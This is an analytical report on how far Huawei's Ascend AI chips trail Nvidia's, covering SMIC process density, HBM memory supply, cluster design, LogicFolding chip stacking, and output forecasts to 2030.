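SMIC's N+3 process, which some reports describe as 5 nm, has a density of 113 million transistors per square millimetre. That is well above the roughly 91 million of TSMC's first 7 nm process and almost the same as TSMC's N6. TSMC's 5 nm process, in production since 2020, has about 138 million. Epoch AI puts SMIC's next process, N+4, at 137 million and expects it in an Ascend chip in late 2028. If no other product uses it sooner, SMIC will reach that density eight years after TSMC.

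Transistor densities are comparable only if analysts calculate them in the same way. Huawei's roadmap gives 155 million transistors per square millimetre for its 2025 phone chip, which SMIC makes, compared with 138 million for TSMC's 5 nm process. The higher figure alone does not show that SMIC has passed that process.

SMIC took about six years to get from 14 nm to N+3, while TSMC took four or five to make the same advance. SMIC therefore took 1.2 to 1.5 times as long as the company it was following, whereas the average imitator in Mansfield's study took 0.7 times as long as the innovator. The comparison is rough because Mansfield measured the development of single products, but it suggests that SMIC didn't get the usual advantage of going second, probably because it had to work without EUV machines.

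In memory, the lag is about two years if CXMT's first small batches of HBM3E count as production. Epoch AI estimates a lag of two generations, which is about four years, the time between HBM3 and HBM4.

### How past forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, 2014: 14/16 nm production by 2020 | SMIC started in late 2019 | Almost none |
| Chinese government, 2015: domestic production to meet 40 percent of China's chip demand by 2020 | About 16 percent, including foreign-owned factories | Overestimated China |
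| Press reports, 2020: a Chinese lithography machine for 28 nm chips by the end of 2021 | No sign of one in volume production by then | Overestimated China |
| Widely shared commentary, October 2022: new US controls had reduced Chinese chipmaking to zero | A 7 nm phone processor within a year | Underestimated China |
| *Financial Times*, February 2024: SMIC to make 5 nm chips for Huawei as early as that year | N+3 arrived in late 2025 and was less dense than TSMC's 5 nm | Overestimated China |
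| US Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler, June 2025: Huawei able to make at most 200,000 AI chips that year | About 800,000, according to Epoch AI | Underestimated China |

These are well-known forecasts and not a random sample, so they cannot give a reliable error rate. The overestimates mostly came from treating a target or an early report as a sign that volume production was close. The two underestimates came from people who expected the controls to work immediately and missed workarounds, such as using DUV machines to make finer chips than usual and drawing on stockpiles.

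Kessler's forecast of 200,000 may have been better than it looks. Given how many foreign parts Huawei used that year, it could have been a reasonable estimate of what Chinese factories could supply. Forecasts of Chinese know-how and Chinese output can differ by a factor of four.

### What the base rates show, and why they may mislead

A lag of about four to six years is common among serious followers. The Soviet Union had one in 1985, Samsung started about four years behind in 1983, and SMIC has been in or near this range since 2019. Samsung caught up within a decade, the Soviet Union never did, and SMIC's lag has grown. The size of a lag is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last. Access to foreign machines, partners and customers is a better one, at least in these cases.

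Very few cases exist, and the famous ones are mostly successes. Of the 32 companies in Irwin and Klenow's data, only Samsung, Micron and Hyundai's chip business, now SK Hynix, are leading DRAM makers today. Someone who studied only those three would think catching up or keeping up was normal.

China differs from both groups. Its chipmakers face tighter limits on equipment than Samsung or TSMC ever did, and the best foreign companies cannot freely work with them. But unlike the Soviet Union, China has an enormous civilian electronics industry, and it legally imported far better machines than Soviet front companies could smuggle. Its companies also sell phones and computers in competitive markets, so they find out quickly when a chip is bad.

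## Estimating how long the present lead will last

Samsung in 1983 and the Soviet Union in 1985 were about equally far behind the leaders in chips, but only Samsung caught up. To forecast Huawei's lag, an analyst therefore has to work out what is holding the company back and when that might change.

### A model of the lag

The reasoning that gave a follower's ship date also gives its lag. If Huawei works on design, manufacturing process, memory, packaging and software at once, its overall lag behind Nvidia is roughly the longest of the separate lags:

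L = max(D, P, M, K, S)

Here D is the lag in design, P in the manufacturing process, M in memory, K in packaging and S in software, all in years. A leak shortens the lag in its area by however much time it saves. The table uses illustrative lags and leaves out packaging on the assumption that it is never the slowest part.

| Event | Design | Process | Memory | Software | Overall lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
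| No leak | 2 | 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Design leak worth 2 years | 0 | 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Process leak worth 2 years | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Process and memory leaks worth 2 years each | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The process leak shortens the overall lag by only six months, because memory then takes the longest. The two leaks in the last row save a total of four years in their own areas but shorten the overall lag by only a year and a half, so adding up the time saved by each leak overstates their combined effect.

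The same arithmetic applies to export controls. In this example, a ban that added a year to the process lag would add a year to the total, but adding two years to the design lag would not change it.

The model is too rigid in some ways. Poor software rarely stops a company from shipping a chip, but it makes the chip slower. Designers can also work around a shortage, as Huawei did when it gave the 950PR slower memory and aimed it at tasks that need less bandwidth.

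### Compensating with larger systems

The model's biggest failure is that it compares individual chips, while customers buy systems, and a system of many weak chips can outperform one with fewer strong chips. Huawei plans to connect 8,192 Ascend 950s, which would have a combined peak of about 16,400 petaflops in FP4. Nvidia's rack of 72 Rubins has about 2,500. Huawei could therefore offer a more powerful system years before it can make an equally powerful chip, though its system would use about 114 times as many chips as Nvidia's.

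The network determines how much of that peak a customer can use. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Epoch AI explains that Huawei cannot do this for thousands of chips, so it connects 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Each chip can send one terabyte a second into the network, but data going to a distant pod shares links with other traffic and may arrive much more slowly. This arrangement suits models made of many specialised parts, called experts, if the software keeps most of the traffic local.

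Part of Huawei's evidence for the benefit comes from simulation. *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026) reports that the company's researchers simulated clusters of 100,000 chips and found that building them from units of about 4,000 chips, instead of eight-chip servers, raised the share of peak speed in use by a factor of 2.75. Huawei also said that communication takes more than 40 percent of training time in a conventional cluster. If it took exactly 40 percent, eliminating it would make training only 1.67 times as fast. A factor of 2.75 would require communication to take about 64 percent of the time, or some other improvement. At the same event, Huawei also gave a lower figure, a rise from 20 to 35 percent of peak speed, which is a factor of 1.75.

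Larger systems also don't increase the supply of chips. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 would fill about 180 systems of 8,192 chips each. McGuire calculated that, on very generous assumptions, Huawei could make about 600 systems by 2027, while Nvidia made almost 300,000 racks. Huawei can give a few large customers competitive systems this way, but it can't supply China with as much computing power as Nvidia supplies to everyone else.

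### Epoch AI's projection for single chips

Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia in single-chip performance until at least 2030, mainly because of transistor density. TSMC's process for Rubin is about twice as dense as SMIC's N+3, and TSMC plans to introduce a 1.6 nm-class process by 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class one in 2029. SMIC should improve too, but not fast enough to reduce TSMC's twofold advantage.

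In its 2025 roadmap, Huawei planned to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. SMIC's next process would improve performance by a factor of only about 1.2, so the remaining factor of 3.3 would have to come from larger dies, more dies per package and better design. Nvidia can use larger packages as well. TSMC plans to increase its package size from 5.5 times that of its largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

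Huawei's targets for the Ascend 970 were 8 petaflops in FP4, 4 petaflops in FP8 and 14.4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. Meeting them would bring the chip close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, and so put Huawei four years behind.

In September 2026, after Epoch AI had made these calculations, Huawei doubled the FP4 speed planned for the 960PR (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*). That chip should now reach the 970's 8 petaflops in the third quarter of 2027. If that is close enough to count as matching the B200, the lag in FP4 would fall to just under three years.

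The improvement is smaller on other measures. The 960DT, due in early 2027, will do 2 petaflops in FP8, which only just matches the H100 of 2022. It compares better on memory bandwidth, which ServerNews gives as 9.6 terabytes a second. Nvidia reached 8 in late 2024, so the lag there would be a little over two years, though Nvidia's Rubin already has 22.

In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) took the new roadmap into account and still expected Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia in both chip performance and total output until 2030. They estimated the planned improvement over two Ascend generations at sevenfold, and attributed part of it to a redesign that favours low-precision arithmetic. The redesign helps customers whose models run well in FP4, but does less for those that need higher precision.

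### Total output to 2030

Epoch AI's forecast of total output depends mainly on memory. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT will devote 5,000 silicon wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It then estimates how many working stacks the wafers will yield and assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of them in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for the rest. A smaller company, XMC, adds about a tenth as much.

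Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Its share of the memory bandwidth shipped would be higher, at 3.2 percent. These estimates are rough. The forecast treats the wafer figures as year-end rates and allows five months for a wafer to become a finished chip, and those two assumptions alone reduce the 2026 estimate by three quarters. But even at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges, Nvidia would still produce more than 20 times as much as Huawei.

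Nvidia's lead over Huawei in computing power comes mostly from having more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, but by 2028 getting more computing power from each gigabyte matters almost as much. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a gap of almost 200 times. In 2028 the two factors are 11 and 9, for a gap of about 100 times. Even if Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia in 2028, it would produce only a ninth as much computing power.

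Epoch AI also considers what would happen if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese makers. At $15 a gigabyte, this would cost more than $40 billion and provide about 2.7 billion gigabytes, enough for 9 million Ascend 960s with 288 gigabytes each. Huawei's output would rise to roughly 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. Smuggling on that scale is implausible, so the scenario is best read as an upper limit.

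In another scenario, Chinese memory makers expand very quickly and process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030, 30 percent of them for HBM. That is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia made about 9 million in 2025, based on McGuire's figures for its chip mix, and is making an estimated 23 million in 2026. Huawei would therefore still be four to five years behind Nvidia in output.

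The forecast may underestimate how many chips Huawei will make with memory slower than HBM. Epoch AI saw no sign in the earlier roadmap that Huawei would use anything but HBM after the 950PR. The revised roadmap includes a 960PR with a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth, which suggests that Huawei may use slower memory again. If Huawei made 2 million of these chips in 2028 and each counted as one or two H100s, they would add computing power equal to 2 to 4 percent of Nvidia's output.

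### LogicFolding

Huawei plans to overcome SMIC's limits with LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of logic on another. Engineers divide a block of circuits between two dies and connect the dies by hybrid bonding, which joins their copper pads directly. Most HBM stacks use solder bumps instead, but those are too large and too far apart for the signals inside a processor.

Stacking fits up to twice as many transistors into the same area. Some signals can also take a short vertical path instead of a long wire across the die, so the chip can run faster or use less power. Huawei hopes to stack memory on logic as well. A die normally exchanges data with memory through its edges, and doubling the length of each side quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the total edge length. Memory bonded on top of the logic could connect across the logic die's whole surface.

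Huawei is folding its Kirin phone chips first. It reports that folding the 2026 model increased transistor density by 54 percent and allowed either a 41 percent cut in power or a 13 percent higher clock speed, but not both at once. Even on this small chip, Huawei folds only the most critical parts.

A phone chip is much easier to stack than an accelerator. In the earlier yield example, 70 percent of phone-sized dies worked, but only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies did. If Huawei bonds whole wafers together, it cannot choose which dies are paired, so both dies would work in 49 percent of phone-chip stacks but only about 1 percent of stacks of the large dies. For 400-square-millimetre dies, like those in the 950, the figure is about 12 percent. Testing the dies first and bonding them one at a time would avoid much of this waste, but it is slower.

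Heat is another obstacle. Stacked layers are harder to cool, and an accelerator uses hundreds of watts, while a phone chip uses perhaps 10. Phones also sell in the tens of millions, which gives Huawei's suppliers a lot of practice. Huawei therefore plans to use LogicFolding in several generations of phone chips before trying it in an accelerator, the Ascend 990, in 2030.

Nvidia will probably stack logic layers before Huawei does. Its Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly stack two layers made on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process, giving a combined density of over 500 million transistors per square millimetre. An unfolded Ascend on SMIC's N+4 would have 137 million per square millimetre, and two full layers would have 274 million. LogicFolding could therefore reduce Nvidia's density advantage from nearly four times to about two if Nvidia made no progress beyond Feynman.

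Huawei's target for 2031 is 400 million, roughly the density that a 1.4 nm process would achieve without stacking. Reaching it may take more than two layers, which would worsen the problems with yield and cooling. The chip would also use more power than one made on a 1.4 nm process, because its transistors would still be 5 to 7 nm class.

### How other forecasts compare

McGuire's forecast for the Council on Foreign Relations is more pessimistic about Huawei. He estimated that Huawei would produce 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027 even if it made 4 million chips, and that increasing its production a hundredfold would not bring it to half of Nvidia's total. He was arguing for keeping US export controls, which gave him a reason to stress Huawei's weakness, but he assumed high production figures for Huawei, which makes his conclusion more convincing.

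McGuire and Epoch AI agree, but their results are not independent. Both start from the companies' roadmaps and use estimates of Chinese memory production from the research firm SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues had identified HBM as the main bottleneck in September 2025. If those estimates are too low, both forecasts of output could be wrong in the same direction.

TechInsights is less definite. In April 2026 it called the question of whether China can build competitive accelerators without the latest factories "more nuanced" than most policymakers realise, but its summary gives no estimate in years that could be checked later. The company sells its detailed analyses, so it benefits if the question seems complicated. Its point that chips can compete without the best process is still sound, because an accelerator that costs less or suits a particular job may sell well while remaining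 years behind.

In September 2025 Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, said that China would probably lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time" (The Digital Insider, 2025, *Huawei announces new Ascend chips, to power world's most powerful clusters*). A year later Huawei conceded that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). It also postponed its overseas launch because of Chinese demand (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). These admissions deserve more weight than Huawei's performance targets because admitting such limits could put off customers.

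Other Chinese claims describe current sales and performance and do not predict whether Huawei will catch up. Xu said in autumn 2026 that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), but sales there are a poor guide to chip quality. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, estimated that four Ascends do the work of one Nvidia Blackwell. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* calculates 4.5 to 5.1 for the 950 series, so his estimate is slightly generous to Huawei. Liang was answering investors' questions about DeepSeek's own computing power and had a reason to be optimistic.

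### What could shorten the lead

China has begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin) identifies the maker as Aishengna, a state-owned Shanghai company that has absorbed teams from two Chinese lithography firms. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and to deliver the first ones to customers including SMIC and CXMT.

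Those 25 machines compare with about 180 that China imported between 2021 and 2024. The 25 still need testing and fall well short of ASML's models. Analysts at JP Morgan warned that making a handful is very different from making machines that can process thousands of wafers accurately and reliably. Even if the new machines work, they will not print finer patterns than SMIC's existing DUV machines, so they will not reduce its process lag. They are mainly insurance in case foreign governments stop ASML from selling or servicing its machines in China.

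A usable Chinese EUV machine would reduce the process lag, but probably not before 2030, since even the first working chips from the Shenzhen prototype may not come until then. Allowing ASML to sell EUV machines to China would reduce it much sooner, though SMIC would still have to develop a process around them and raise its yield. In the example at the start of this section, an EUV machine that cut the process lag from 4.5 years to 2 years would cut the overall lag only to 4 years unless memory improved too.

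More HBM would raise Huawei's output soonest, since memory limits it now. Relaxing US controls on HBM would work faster than any Chinese expansion, because South Korean companies already make the stacks Huawei needs. More HBM would do less for single-chip performance, which increasingly depends on logic.

Selling finished chips to China would leave Huawei's lag unchanged but give Chinese AI companies more computing power. McGuire estimated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. That would be more than three times Huawei's estimated 2026 output. The think tank IFP found that companies used earlier AI chips to train leading models for roughly four years after the chips' release. The H200 came out in 2024, so if that pattern holds, it would remain useful for such training until about 2028.

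AI-assisted chip design would probably have little effect on the overall lag at first. Halving the design lag from two years to one leaves the total in the example at 4.5 years. AI could shorten the lag more if it helped SMIC and CXMT find the causes of defects, but TSMC and the South Korean memory makers can use similar tools and have more production data to train them on.

Huawei's software could improve faster than its factories. 李 reports that outside developers now make up 61 percent of CANN's monthly active developers, outnumbering Huawei's own for the first time. The community is still small, with 5,270 active developers in total, according to AsiaOne.

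Nvidia could also slow down. Its densest Rubin Ultra racks have reportedly slipped to 2028, and high memory prices may force Nvidia to give the chip much less memory than planned. Epoch AI expects Rubin Ultra to be between one and two times as fast as Rubin in FP4. At the low end of that range, Nvidia would make hardly any progress between Rubin and Feynman, which would give Huawei time to reduce the ratio.

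### What could lengthen it

If Feynman ships on time with two layers of logic, it will give Nvidia a new advantage two years before Huawei's first folded accelerator. Nvidia's engineers would also learn how to design and cool large stacked chips before Huawei's do. So far Huawei's design lag has been shorter than its manufacturing lag, but it could grow in chip stacking.

Tighter export controls could delay LogicFolding further. Hybrid bonding needs machines that align and join wafers, and the United States and its allies do not restrict most of these machines. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Chinese companies have already bought many of the machines, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own in March 2026, but if exports were banned, replacing the foreign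 ones could still take years. Restricting spare parts and repairs for DUV machines would do more immediate damage, because SMIC depends on those machines for everything it makes for Huawei.

Huawei may also have trouble with its plan, which relies on larger packages that are harder to assemble and more expensive to scrap when they fail. Once it uses up its foreign dies and memory, it will have no stockpile to make up for delays at SMIC or CXMT.

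Faster progress in AI could widen the performance ratio even if the lag in years stayed the same. A four-year lag means a ratio of 16 if the leader's chips double in speed every year, but 39 if AI tools raise the yearly factor to 2.5. Manufacturing limits this effect, since a new production process takes years to develop however quickly engineers design chips.

### Three separate estimates

The ranges below are judgements based on this evidence, not the output of a statistical model.

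| Lead | Estimate | What would put it at the low end | What would put it at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design knowledge | 1 to 3 years, possibly none by 2030 | Chinese AI labs help Huawei improve its chips and CANN, and American design tools stay available | Nvidia masters stacked logic first, or Huawei lacks tools for designing it |
| Single-chip performance | 3 to 5 years in 2028, 3 to 6 in 2030 | Huawei meets its roadmap and gets memory close to the best available | Packaging yields are poor, or LogicFolding slips past 2030 |
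| Total output | Nvidia 20 to 100 times ahead in 2028 | Huawei makes millions of chips with slower memory and smuggles some HBM | Huawei relies on Chinese HBM alone |

The estimate for design is the least certain, because nobody can observe what Huawei would make with access to TSMC's best process. The strongest evidence for a short lag is the 910A, which beat Nvidia's V100 while Huawei could still use TSMC. Huawei's quick adoption of FP4 also suggests a short lag. CANN's immaturity is a reason to put the estimate above zero.

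Huawei's plans for 2027 imply that its individual chips will lag by about two years in memory bandwidth, three in FP4 and more than four in FP8. A buyer who mostly runs finished models may therefore find Huawei closer than the table suggests, but one who trains large models in FP8 will not.

The output range excludes smuggling on the scale of Epoch AI's scenario, which would reduce Nvidia's lead to a factor of about nine. The fastest plausible expansion of Chinese memory production could give Huawei 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents by 2030. That would be 6 to 9 percent of Nvidia's 2030 output if Nvidia's output doubled between 2028 and 2030.

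Catching up after 2030 would require Huawei to improve much faster than Nvidia. If Huawei is four years behind in 2030, it would have to make nine years of Nvidia's progress in five to catch up by 2035. Samsung made about 13 years of progress in nine when it caught up in memory chips between 1983 and 1992. At that pace, Huawei would catch up in 2039, but Samsung, unlike Huawei, could buy any machine it wanted.
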